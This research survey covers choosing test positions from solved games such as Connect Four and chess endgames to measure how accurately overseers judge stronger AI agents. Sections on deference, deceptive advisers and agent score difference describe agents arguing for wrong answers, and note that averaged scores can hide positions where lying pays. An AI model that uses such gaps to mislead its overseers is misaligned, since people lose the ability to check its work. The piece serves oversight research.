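# Choosing Test Positions from Solved Games to Score an Overseer's Judgments

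## Solved games, overseers and what accuracy means

A solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known. In noughts and crosses, for example, two players who make no mistakes always draw. Computers have solved much larger games, including Connect Four and checkers, and for some of these a program can give the correct result of any position that could come up. Such programs interest people who study the supervision of AI systems, because they can measure how well a person or a weak model judges a stronger model's work only on questions whose answers they can check.

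The wider problem is called scalable oversight. Developers train language models partly on human feedback, and people find it harder to give accurate feedback as the models become more capable than they are. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe scalable oversight as the search for training methods that use AI's growing abilities to keep human feedback accurate past that point.

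Experiments on the problem involve an *overseer*, the human or model whose judgments the experimenter scores, and an *agent*, the player or adviser whose moves or claims the overseer judges. The agent is usually the stronger of the two. Kenton and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the agent, and the same model and several weaker ones as overseers. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks. The agent argued for an answer, the overseer chose between two answers, and the researchers checked that choice against the dataset's labels.

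In one arrangement, a single adviser chose which answer to argue for, and the overseers were just as convinced when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. Without the labels, an observer would have seen the overseers agreeing with the adviser, but not that the adviser was sometimes wrong.

Hard questions with reliable labels are scarce. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, surveyed the available benchmarks for a similar experiment and found most of them either too easy for current models or unreliably labelled. They chose programming-contest problems and a set of 120 abstract grid puzzles. A solved game avoids both problems. Its labels are exact, and it can have trillions of positions, from trivial ones to ones no human player could judge. The experimenter still has to decide which positions to use.

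### The value of a position

The *game value* of a position is its result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly from there. Backward induction computes it by starting from finished games and working back towards the beginning. For example, suppose two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of three, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A win for the player about to move scores +1 and a loss scores −1.

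- With no counters left, the opponent has just taken the last one, so the position is worth −1.
- With one counter left, the player takes it and wins: +1.
- With two left, the player can take both and win: +1. Taking only one would hand the opponent a win, but a player needs just one good move.
- With three left, either move leaves the opponent a pile worth +1, so the position is worth −1, and whoever moves first loses.

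In general, for a position $p$ with legal moves $m$, each leading to a new position $p \cdot m$,

$$V(p) = \max_{m} \; -V(p \cdot m),$$

and the rules of the game fix $V$ where play has ended. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent, whose gain is the mover's loss. A draw counts 0. Any move that attains the maximum is *value-preserving*: it does not worsen the result for the player who makes it.

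Nothing changes in principle for a serious game. The difficulty is the number of positions.

### Which positions a solution can label

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid seven columns wide and six high, and the first to line up four of their own wins. The game has 4,531,985,219,092 reachable positions. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann published that count in 2008, and John Tromp later arrived at it independently.

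Tromp, in *John's Connect Four Playground*, credits the first solution of Connect Four to James Allen, who announced it on 1 October 1988, and the second to Victor Allis, who followed fifteen days later. Both were *weak* solutions, meaning that they give the value of the starting position (here a win for the first player) and a strategy that secures it against any reply. A weak solution is enough to win the game but much less useful for marking an overseer's answers, because the strategy need not cover positions reached after its own side departs from it, nor make the most of the other side's errors. For example, Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, notes that a strategy that guarantees a draw is still a valid weak solution even if it misses a win after an opponent's blunder.

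An *ultra-weak* solution labels only the starting position. The classic case is Hex, in which two players place stones to connect opposite sides of a board and no draw is possible. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could place a stone anywhere and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. So the first player must have a winning strategy, but the argument doesn't show what that strategy is.

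An experimenter who wants to be able to label any position needs a *strong* solution, which gives the value of every position that legal play can reach. Tromp built one for Connect Four in the 1990s by storing the value of every position eight plies into the game (a ply is one move by one player), which took about 40,000 hours of computing. A search program that uses this database can find the value of any position in seconds.

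A complete table came only with Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*. Böck's method works on sets of positions instead of single ones. It describes each position by 50 yes-or-no variables and stores a whole set as a binary decision diagram, a branching chart of questions about those variables, on which a computer can carry out logical operations without listing the members. A forward pass starts from the empty board and builds the set of all positions at each ply, up to the full board at ply 42. A backward pass then sorts each set in three:

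- a position is won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent;
- it is drawn if no move wins but some move leads to a draw;
- everything else is lost, including positions where the opponent has just completed a line.

The computation applies the rules of the three-counter game to billions of positions at a time. It took 47 hours on one processor core with 128 GB of memory, and the resulting table fills 89.6 GB. An earlier team had estimated 93 days for a related method. The result agrees with that team's partial solution, and Böck's position count matches earlier counts, so there is little reason to doubt the labels. Of the seven possible first moves, the centre column wins for the first player, two draw and four lose.

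Takizawa's *semi-strong* solution, a newer notion between weak and strong, gives exact values on a limited set of positions, the *certified region*. Its construction selects one best move for every position, with a set rule for breaking ties. The region contains every position that can arise when at least one player always makes the selected move. For Connect Four, the stored solution holds 342,134,570 positions, about one in 13,000 of the total. The region's share of possible positions falls quickly as a game goes on, from 477 of 16,422 with six discs on the board to 25,741 of about 12.2 million with twelve.

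Using a semi-strong solution to mark an overseer restricts the test before any position is chosen. The solution covers positions reached after any number of blunders by one player, but not those reached after blunders by both, unless a different order of moves happens to lead to the same board. Even a game without errors can leave the covered region if each player at some point chooses an equally good move over the one the tie-breaking rule selects. This restriction may be necessary to get exact labels for a large game. When Takizawa tried to list every position of Othello on a 6×6 board, storage ran out after more than 4.4 trillion positions, with the count complete only up to 25 of a possible 36 discs. The semi-strong solution of the same game stores 97 million positions.

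Chess is restricted in a different way: nobody has solved the full game, but endgame tables cover positions with few pieces left. Programs build them by retrograde analysis, the same backward labelling, starting from checkmates. Tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. There are 423,836,835,667,331 such positions, according to a reader's comment under Lichess' *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Lichess' *Op1*, a partial table of 63 TiB, adds a large subset of the practical positions with eight pieces. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, syzygy does not expect the full eight-piece set before the end of 2030.

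An endgame within the tables' piece limit is a strongly solved game, and *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) treats two chess endgames that way. But a test built on the tables can't include openings or crowded middlegames. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that correct endgame play sometimes follows artificial-looking lines with counter-intuitive moves, so an overseer with sound general instincts may do worse in endgames than in other phases of the game.

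### Strong and weak oracles

The solver or table that supplies the game value is the *oracle*. Oracles differ in how much information they give about a position. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used two oracles to measure the errors of value networks, neural networks trained to estimate the value of a position. Their Connect Four solver, which they call a *strong oracle*, returns the result and the number of moves to the end of the game, in under a second for every position. Their solver for 7×7 Hex, which has roughly $10^{22}$ positions, is a *weak oracle* that returns only win or loss.

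"Strength" refers to how many positions a solution covers, but to how much information an oracle gives about each position. Böck's table is a strong solution but, on its own, a weak oracle, because it records wins, draws and losses but not distances. Böck added a search to find the fastest win or the slowest loss. Using the table, the search takes 9.2 seconds to confirm that the first player wins in 41 plies from the empty board.

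A weak oracle is enough to mark a judgment about who wins. Distance to the result matters for two other tasks. The first is sorting positions by that distance, which is a rough guide to difficulty. Boige and colleagues could sort their Connect Four positions this way, but for Hex, where the solver is slow as well as weak, they made do with a single unsorted set of 445. The second is choosing moves. A weak oracle cannot distinguish moves that prolong a lost game from moves that lose quickly, so it plays arbitrarily in lost positions, and test positions taken from its games will reflect that play.

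### Accuracy under a position distribution

Suppose the oracle is perfect and covers the whole game. An overseer's accuracy still depends on which positions the experimenter puts to it. Write $D(s)$ for the probability that position $s$ enters the test. Then

$$\mathrm{Acc}_D = \sum_s D(s)\,\Pr(\text{the overseer is right on } s).$$

The experimenter controls the first factor, and the second depends on the overseer and what the agent tells it. Boige and colleagues use a measure of the same form for their networks, averaging the gap between estimated and exact value over a fixed set of positions.

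The effect is easy to see in Counting-to-21, a variant of Nim in which players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21 and whoever takes the last token wins. Backward induction shows that a player facing 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens loses against perfect play, while a player can force a win from any other pile. An overseer might have learned that five is a losing pile but believe that all the others are winning.

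| How the experimenter picks positions | Positions the overseer gets right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every pile from 1 to 21, equally often | 18 of 21 | 86% |
| Every position in a game where a perfect player moves first | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Only the piles that the perfect player leaves for the opponent | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The overseer and the oracle are the same in all three rows. Every figure is correct, and a report that gave only "86%" or only "25%" would be accurate about its own test.

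The difference between an overseer's accuracy under two distributions $D$ and $D'$ is $\sum_s (D(s) - D'(s))\Pr(\text{right on } s)$. It is zero if the overseer is equally reliable on every position, or if the change of distribution is uncorrelated with where the overseer errs. Neither is likely in practice, because a stronger player steers towards different positions than a weaker one, and some of those are harder to judge. The mix of wins, draws and losses also changes, which changes the score a guesser would get.

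A larger test gives a more precise estimate of $\mathrm{Acc}_D$ but does not remove its dependence on $D$. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about four percentage points with 128 independently drawn positions and a little over one with 1,500. There is also no neutral distribution to use instead. Giving each of the 4.5 trillion Connect Four positions the same weight is itself a choice, and it favours boards that no sensible pair of players would produce. Boige and colleagues describe the same problem for training data, where a narrow sample can miss important positions and a broad one can consist mostly of irrelevant ones.

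### Games in oversight research so far

Counting-to-21 comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capabilities of the two sides. Engels, Baek and colleagues used the game to try out their model of how skill at one task grows with general ability. They explained the rules to a range of language models, had each write a program to play the game, and set the programs against one another. They compared the programs' Elo ratings (the rating system chess players use) with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on model answers. Skill at the game was flat for the weakest models, rose with general ability, and levelled off once models found the optimal strategy.

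The study used its one solved game to compare players. Programs were scored on their wins and losses against each other, without using the known solution, and no overseer looked at a pile of tokens and judged who was winning. Engels and colleagues did study overseers in four other settings, none of them a solved game: the party game Mafia, debates before a judge, the detection of backdoors in code, and a simulated escape by an AI system.

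Nobody appears to have published an experiment that scores an overseer on a solved game and varies where the positions come from. The closest studies score players, value networks and language models against exact solvers, or against strong engines when the game is too large to solve. They give fairly direct evidence about how sources of positions differ and which positions are hard, but weaker evidence about how accurate an overseer would be. An overseer, unlike a value network, may have to judge a position while an agent argues for the wrong answer. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, overseers with a single adviser found the wrong answer as convincing as the right one.

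## What the overseer is asked and what guessing scores

To turn a position into a test item, an experimenter needs a question whose answer the oracle can grade. The overseer might have to state the game value, say whether a proposed move preserves it, or choose between two moves or two advisers. An overseer can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another, and the score from guessing also differs between them.

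### Stating the value

If the overseer is asked who wins under perfect play, each position has exactly one right answer. Any position can therefore be used, including lost ones, regardless of how many good moves it has. The experimenter only has to specify whether "win" means a win for the player about to move or for the player who started the game.

An overseer can get the value right without knowing how to play the position. The overseer in the Counting-to-21 example knows that five is a losing pile but believes that all the others are winning. This overseer correctly calls 12 a win, but would reject the only winning move, which is to take two tokens and leave ten, because the overseer believes that ten wins for the opponent.

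### Judging a proposed move

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied the mistakes of human chess players in endgames with at most six pieces. They call a move a *blunder* if it worsens the game value for the player who makes it. In a position $P$ with $n(P)$ legal moves, of which $b(P)$ are blunders,

$$0 \le b(P) \le n(P) - 1,$$

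because at least one move always preserves the value.

When several moves preserve the value, "yes" is the right answer for all of them. The question therefore has to be about the result under perfect play, not whether the move is good. Anderson and colleagues point out that two moves can both keep a draw while one makes the game much harder for the opponent. A strong player could reasonably call the less demanding move a mistake, and that answer would be wrong according to the oracle.

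The experimenter must exclude positions with $b(P) = 0$ because they offer no wrong move to propose, so an overseer who approves every move would always be right. These include all lost positions, since no move can make the result worse, and the won and drawn positions where every move preserves the result. Anderson and colleagues excluded them all. So does ARENA's *Connect-4 Pons-labelled policy eval*, a set of 6,705 Connect Four positions for measuring how close a trained network is to perfect play. It includes a position only if the player to move can reach at least two different results.

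One position in that set has 32 discs on the board and two full columns. Dropping a disc in the rightmost column wins, and each of the other four open columns loses. If the experimenter proposes a legal move at random, an overseer who always says "no" is right four times out of five. In a position with one blunder among five moves, the same overseer is right one time in five. Anderson and colleagues found that positions with a single blunder and positions with a single good move were both common in real games, so an overseer who always gives the same answer could get almost any score. If the experimenter proposes a blunder exactly half the time, that overseer scores 50%.

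Dropping these positions leaves no lost positions in a set of move questions, while a set of value questions may contain many. The two accuracies are therefore measured on different positions, even if the experimenter drew both sets from the same pool.

A correct "no" also doesn't show that the overseer saw what was wrong with the move. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments check whether the overseer rejects a flawed solution, but few check whether the overseer found the flaw. They had to pay experts to annotate the errors. In a solved game, the experimenter can ask the overseer for the reply that exploits the blunder and check it against the oracle.

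### Choosing between moves or advisers

When the overseer chooses between two moves, the right answer is the one that leads to the better result for the player making it, even if it doesn't preserve the position's value. For example, in a won position, a move that draws is better than a move that loses, although both are blunders.

If two moves lead to the same result, neither is the better answer, so the experimenter should discard the pair. A strong oracle could break the tie by distance to the end of the game, but the question would then be which move wins faster, and an overseer who correctly saw that both moves win could still be marked wrong.

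Guessing scores 50% if the better move is equally likely to come first or second. Kenton and colleagues found that language models acting as overseers often favoured one of the two places, especially after a debate. Randomising the order was enough to keep this bias from distorting average accuracy.

Two chess projects give the player advisers instead of bare moves. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes giving a player a much stronger program as an adviser, randomly set either to help the player or to make the player lose. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, the player had one honest human adviser and two deceptive ones, and a third party assigned the roles in private. A deceptive adviser may well recommend a good move, perhaps to gain trust, and a player who follows that advice chooses correctly while trusting a liar. The solved-game oracle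 can score only the move, so an experimenter who wants to know whether the overseer can spot the liar needs a separate score for that.

### Base rates in Connect Four

Value questions have a less obvious problem with guessing, because the experimenter may not know how common each answer is. Tromp's *Connect-4* (1995), a well-known dataset in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) machine-learning repository, shows how large this problem can be. It contains the 67,557 legal eight-ply Connect Four positions in which nobody has won and the next move is not forced. It gives each position's value for the first player, who is also the player about to move. Tromp took the data from the eight-ply database behind his strong solution.

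UCI's description of the set gives no class counts, but the record of the same data on the sharing site OpenML, Tromp's *connect-4* (2017), lists 44,473 positions (65.8%) in the largest class and 6,449 (9.5%) in the smallest. The largest class is wins and the smallest is draws, which leaves 16,635 losses (24.6%). An overseer who answers "win" every time scores 66%.

*Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by computing accuracy within each class and then averaging the classes. If the overseer gets $c_k$ of the $n_k$ positions in class $k$ right, and there are $K$ classes,

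$$\mathrm{BA} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \frac{c_k}{n_k}.$$

An overseer who always answers "win" is right on all the wins and none of the draws or losses, so $\mathrm{BA} = (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3$.

*Cohen's kappa* instead subtracts the agreement one would expect by chance. Write $p_o$ for plain accuracy, $t_k$ for the share of positions whose true value is $k$, and $g_k$ for the share of the overseer's answers that are $k$. Then

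$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k t_k\, g_k.$$

Always answering "win" makes $g_{\text{win}} = 1$, so $p_e = 0.658$. That equals $p_o$, and $\kappa = 0$.

Now suppose a second overseer knows something about the game. It judges 60% of the positions in every class correctly and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong answers. "Win" then makes up 46% of its answers, "loss" 30% and "draw" 24%. Chance agreement is $0.658 \times 0.463 + 0.246 \times 0.298 + 0.095 \times 0.238 \approx 0.40$, so $\kappa = (0.60 - 0.40)/(1 - 0.40) \approx 0.33$.

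| Overseer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "win" | 66% | 33% | 0 |
| Guesses at random in proportion to the class sizes | 50% | 33% | 0 |
| Right on 60% of every class | 60% | 60% | 0.33 |

By plain accuracy, the overseer who knows something about Connect Four comes out behind the one who never looks at the board.

Kappa changes with the class mix. When the test has equal numbers of wins, draws and losses, the informed overseer's kappa rises from 0.33 to 0.40 with no change in skill. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) objects to kappa partly for this reason. It also argues that kappa measures consistency between two raters, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when one of them is the truth. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* (Delgado and Tibau, 2019) shows that a worse classifier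 can get the higher kappa when classes are unbalanced.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, and their reason carries over to move questions. Suppose an overseer flags a share $h$ of an agent's blunders and, wrongly, a share $f$ of its sound moves. If the agent blunders on a share $x$ of its moves, the overseer flags

$$y = hx + f(1 - x).$$

For two agents whose blunder rates differ by $\Delta x$, the flagged rates differ by $(h - f)\,\Delta x$. The factor $h - f$, known as *Youden's J*, equals $2\,\mathrm{BA} - 1$ when there are two classes, so an overseer with higher balanced accuracy shows the difference between the agents more clearly. In one example on detecting safety violations, the first judge catches 76% of violations and wrongly flags 15% of acceptable answers, while the second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. Because only 8.3% of the answers are violations, the second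 judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), even though the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

That is a good argument for comparing agents. But someone who wants to know how often an overseer will be wrong in use needs plain accuracy, measured at the rate of blunders that will occur there. Balanced accuracy also corrects only for the mix of answers, not for which wins or draws are in the test.

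Balanced accuracy is also noisier than plain accuracy on an unbalanced sample. Among 128 positions sampled at random from the UCI set, only about 12 would be draws, and those 12 would determine a third of the score. For the informed overseer, the standard error is nearly six percentage points, against a little over four for plain accuracy. Collot and colleagues treat unbalanced test sets as unavoidable because nobody knows the labels until someone has paid for them. In a solved game the labels take almost no effort to obtain, so an experimenter can choose equal numbers of wins, draws and losses, which makes the two measures equal.

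### Where the wrong answer comes from

Whether the overseer compares pairs of moves or approves proposed ones, half the moves will be wrong by design. The easiest way to choose the wrong moves is at random. Kenton and colleagues built their two-option questions this way, keeping the correct answer from a multiple-choice test and one randomly chosen wrong answer. In Connect Four, many randomly chosen blunders fail to block three in a row, so an overseer who can look two plies ahead will catch them without understanding much else about the position.

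Errors that are more plausible take more work to produce. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used a language model to write wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The model brainstormed mistakes, drafted at least three false solutions, assessed them and kept the most convincing. Its instructions discouraged arithmetic slips, which would be implausible for agents with calculators, and told it to remove any difference in style that might give the false answer away. For a game, an experimenter could use the blunders of a decent but imperfect player, since at least that player found them tempting.

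When an agent argues for the wrong move, the overseer has to resist its argument as well as judge the board. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), teams of language models played chess against an engine, and a teammate that argued for weak moves did far more damage than one that was honest but weak. The median final score was +198 hundredths of a pawn with neither kind of teammate, +91 with the honest but weak one, and −116 with the one that argued for weak moves.

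An overseer's score also depends on whether the agent picks its own errors. Kenton and colleagues compared advisers who had to argue for an assigned answer with advisers who argued for the answer they preferred. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, overseers did worse if the adviser had chosen it. The team suggests this is probably because questions that fool a strong adviser are harder than average, whereas an assigned error can fall on any question. In a solved game, an agent's own blunders would likewise come mostly from positions it finds difficult. A test that plants errors at random may therefore overstate how well the overseer would catch the agent's own errors.

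### Scoring by deference

An overseer with an adviser can also guess by agreeing with it. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, always agreeing scores 90%.

Suppose the agent is right on a share $q$ of the questions. The overseer accepts a right recommendation with probability $a$ and rejects a wrong one with probability $c$. When rejecting a wrong recommendation counts as correct,

$$\mathrm{Acc} = q\,a + (1 - q)\,c.$$

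An overseer who always defers to the agent has $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, and so scores $q$. With $q = 0.9$, an overseer who catches half of the agent's errors and rejects 10% of its right recommendations scores $0.81 + 0.05 = 86\%$, four points less than one who always defers. To beat deference while catching half the errors, the overseer has to reject fewer than about 5.6% of the right recommendations. Balanced accuracy, which averages the overseer's accuracy on the agent's right and wrong recommendations, is 70% for the overseer who checks and 50% for the one who always defers.

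The experimenter controls $q$ when assigning the agent's side. Kenton and colleagues ran each question twice, with the adviser defending the right answer once and the wrong answer once, so deference would have scored 50%. When the adviser chose which answer to defend, it was right on 88% of questions about an article that only it could read, 84% of ordinary text questions and 71% of questions with images, and deference would have scored the same.

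*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could do better than that. In the first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, with a language model to consult. They knew that the model was usually right, and its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

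Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant. The arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong, although that comparison was exploratory.

For the second study, the team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of web research per question. They all saw a model's answer, again right 75% of the time, and half also saw the model's suggestions about what to look up. Those with suggestions scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including people who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Ten people who did the research without seeing the model's answer scored 73%.

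None of these questions came from games, and the participants had little relevant expertise. But the comparison with deference is easy to reproduce in a solved game, where the oracle can mark both the agent's recommendations and the overseer's verdicts. The oracle has to mark both on the same positions, because an agent that is right 95% of the time over whole games may be right much less often on a test of difficult positions.

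### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues would stop using overseer accuracy to measure an oversight method. Their main argument rests on an imaginary method called OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the overseer always believes it. The overseer's accuracy is excellent if the agent is truthful and capable. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer on over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems. Yet OpenTrust involves no oversight, and if the agent started lying, the overseer would believe every lie.

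They also find the usual comparisons too easy for debate to win. An overseer working alone may have less information than one who hears a debate. An overseer whose only adviser is wrong half the time will naturally do worse than one who always hears both sides.

Their alternative is to measure how much better the agent does by telling the truth. The experimenter runs each two-answer question twice. In one run the agent argues for the true answer, and $p_\top$ is the probability that the overseer then gives to that answer. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and $p_\bot$ is the probability that the overseer gives to the false one. The *agent score difference* is

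$$\mathrm{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

If the overseer believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not sum to one, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero and the agent gains nothing by being honest.

The logarithm becomes infinite at zero, so the experiments used a version based on squared errors, which simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$ and runs from −2 to 2. On 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the overseer, debates between two agents scored between 1.37 and 1.42. An overseer that ignored the agent scored 1.24, and one that read a single argument scored 1.23. Letting the overseer question the single agent lowered the score to between 0.28 and 0.37, apparently because the conversation gave the agent more chances to mislead.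 The experiment was small, and it used models instructed to lie, which may not resemble a model that lies for its own reasons.

ASD does remove one dependence. Since every question runs both ways, the result no longer varies with how often the agent happens to be right. It still depends on the positions, because the reported figure is an average over the test set,

$$\mathrm{ASD}_D = \sum_s D(s)\,\mathrm{ASD}(s),$$

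which has the same form as $\mathrm{Acc}_D$. For a debate in which identical agents speak simultaneously, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the two runs produce the same transcript. Then $p_\bot = 1 - p_\top$, and ASD is only a rescaled score for the overseer's own beliefs.

Base rates also affect the ASD. Suppose an overseer ignores both the board and the agent and gives the first player a 90% chance of winning on every UCI position, with draws excluded. The squared-error ASD is $2(0.9 - 0.1) = 1.6$ on a won position and −1.6 on a lost one. Wins make up 73% of the set, so the average is about 0.73. With equal numbers of wins and losses, it would be zero.

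Averaging can also hide positions where an agent does better by lying. Suppose that on easy positions the overseer believes a truthful agent with probability 0.95 and a lying one with probability 0.05, for an ASD of 1.8. On hard positions it believes the truthful agent with probability 0.7 and the lying one with probability 0.8, for an ASD of −0.2. The average ASD is 1.6 if nine in ten test positions are easy and zero if nine in ten are hard, but in both tests the agent does better by lying about the hard positions.

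Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose that future work examine the worst-case ASD, because one undetected lie may be enough to cause a catastrophe. But adding positions to a test can lower this minimum but never raise it, so a reassuring result may mean that the test left out the positions where lying is advantageous.

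## Random legal positions

The simplest way to get test positions is to pick them at random, which requires no players and no opinion about which positions matter. But a "random position" can be a uniform draw from all reachable positions, a random arrangement of pieces that passes a legality check, or a position from a game of random moves, and these procedures can produce very different tests.

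Connect Four after three plies is small enough to compare move sequences with positions by hand. All seven columns are open for each move, so there are $7^3 = 343$ ways to play the first three moves. According to Böck's table, these lead to only 238 different positions, because some positions can be reached by more than one order of moves.

### Drawing from all reachable positions

In a uniform draw, each of the 238 positions has probability 1/238. A computer can list them and pick one at random. If the game is small enough, the experimenter can test every position instead. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* reports such tests for six game-playing networks, on games with up to 104,399 positions.

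An experimenter can choose randomly among Connect Four's 4.5 trillion positions without an impractically long list of them, if there is a rule for turning a number into a position. *Symbolic and Explicit Search Hybrid through Perfect Hash Functions* (Edelkamp, Kissmann and Rohte, 2014) describes solving versions of Connect Four using a one-to-one mapping between positions and memory addresses. With such a mapping, the experimenter can pick a random address and work out which position belongs to it.

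Böck's decision diagrams offer another way to choose random legal positions. Böck gives each column seven cells, one more than on the real board, and represents each cell with a yes-or-no variable. The lowest free cell in a column is always "yes", which marks the height of the stack. Each cell below it holds a disc and is "yes" if the disc belongs to the first player. A path through the diagram sets the variables one at a time, and the diagram records whether the resulting position is reachable.

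Following random branches would not give a uniform draw, because some branches lead to far more positions than others. The experimenter has to count first:

1. Working up from the bottom of the diagram, store at each node the number of positions below it.
2. Starting from the top, choose between the two branches in proportion to their counts.
3. Where the diagram skips a variable because both values are allowed, toss a fair coin. (The counts must include both possibilities.)
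4. Once every variable has a value, read off the board.

*CCDD* (2022) uses this method for a related kind of diagram. If $C$ is the number of positions below a branch, the rule at each node is

$$\Pr(\text{yes}) = \frac{C(\text{yes})}{C(\text{yes}) + C(\text{no})}.$$

Suppose we draw uniformly from the 238 three-ply positions, and the first question is whether the leftmost column is empty. It is empty in 156 of them, so the draw chooses "empty" with probability 156/238. The second column is also empty in 95 of those 156, so the draw then chooses "empty" again with probability 95/156. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, so every position has probability 1/238 of being drawn. If a fair coin decided the first question, half of the sample would have a disc in the leftmost column, rather than the correct 34%.

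Böck's solution has separate sets of won, drawn and lost positions for each ply. An experimenter who wants equal numbers of wins, draws and losses can therefore choose a ply and a game value, then sample uniformly from that set, such as the 122,495,056 drawn positions with 20 discs on the board.

### Placing pieces and discarding illegal positions

Without a list of all legal positions, one can sample from a larger set that is easy to describe and discard the illegal ones. MathWorld's *Connect Four* gives the smallest case in which some must be discarded. There are 56 ways to arrange one disc of each colour so that neither floats. In seven of them the second player's disc is beneath the first player's, which is impossible because the first player moves first, so 49 positions are legal.

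With two discs for the first player and one for the second, there are 252 arrangements. Fourteen are impossible because all three discs are in one column with the second player's disc at the bottom or top instead of in the middle. If the experimenter picks arrangements with equal probability and discards those 14, the remaining 238 are equally likely. Placing discs this way and then fully checking legality is therefore another way to draw uniformly from the legal positions.

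The check gets harder as the board fills. The experimenter has to determine whether the players could have reached the position by taking turns, without playing on after somebody had won. An experimenter who checks only that no disc floats and that each player has the right number of discs will include boards that no game can produce.

Chess researchers usually settle for a simpler check. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller placed the two kings in every possible way, then added the other pieces one at a time. They merged mirror-image positions and removed those with a pawn on the first or last rank or with a king that the player to move could capture. These rules don't require that a position be reachable from the start of a game.

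For an endgame with more pieces, the experimenter can sample positions first and then check which are legal. Haque's master's thesis, *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021), did this for king, queen and rook against king and queen. Haque drew 1% of the 204,911,280 entries in the endgame's index at random and found that 1,214,165 of them, or 59% of the sample, were legal. *An estimation method for game complexity* (2019) describes how to estimate the number of legal positions in a game from such a sample, by multiplying the size of the larger set by the legal share of the sample. For this endgame, that gives 121.4 million, and the true number is 121.8 million.

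Merging mirror images makes a random draw slightly non-uniform over the original positions. Of the 238 three-ply positions in Connect Four, four are their own mirror images and the other 234 form pairs. Merging leaves 121 positions, and each of the four symmetrical ones has twice the weight it should have relative to the others.

### Playing random moves

In random play, the 343 sequences of three moves are equally likely, but the 238 positions they produce are not. If the three discs are in different columns, the first player could have dropped its two discs in either order, so each of these 105 positions arises in two ways. The other 133 positions each arise in only one way.

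| Position after three plies | Number | Share of a uniform draw | Share under random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three discs in three different columns | 105 | 44% | 61% |
| At least two discs in the same column | 133 | 56% | 39% |

An overseer who judged all the spread-out positions correctly and all the others incorrectly would score 44% on positions sampled uniformly and 61% on positions reached by random play.

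The imbalance grows with the number of moves. A board with one disc in each of six columns can arise from 36 move orders, since each player can drop their three discs in any of six orders. A single stack of six alternating discs can arise from only one move order, so random play reaches the first board 36 times as often.

In general, if $b_i$ is the number of legal moves available at the $i$-th move of a game, the probability that random play reaches position $p$ is

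$$\Pr(p) = \sum_{\text{sequences leading to } p} \; \prod_i \frac{1}{b_i}.$$

The sum favours positions that many orders of moves lead to, and the product favours positions whose players had few alternatives along the way. *Statistics on random chess games* corrects for the product by weighting each random game by the number of legal moves at each step, multiplied together. Every sequence of moves then counts equally, but positions that more sequences lead to still count more. The correction changes nothing in the three-ply example, because all 343 sequences have the same weight.

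The two meanings of "uniform" are easy to confuse. The main Connect Four test set of Boige and colleagues is labelled uniform, but they collected its 1,500 positions from uniformly random *play*. They found these positions extremely varied but often concentrated in the early game, because random games tend to end quickly. To counteract this, they sorted the positions by the number of moves played and the number remaining, and sampled to balance the groups. The result is neither a uniform draw nor ordinary random play. (They also built a second set from near-perfect play.)

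### Where a uniform draw lands

A uniform draw from all Connect Four positions almost never picks an early one. The number of positions rises from 1 on the empty board to 497 billion with 33 discs, then falls. By Böck's counts, 79% of all positions have between 28 and 36 discs. Only about one position in 36,000 has 14 discs or fewer, so a uniform sample of 1,500 would have roughly a 4% chance of containing even one.

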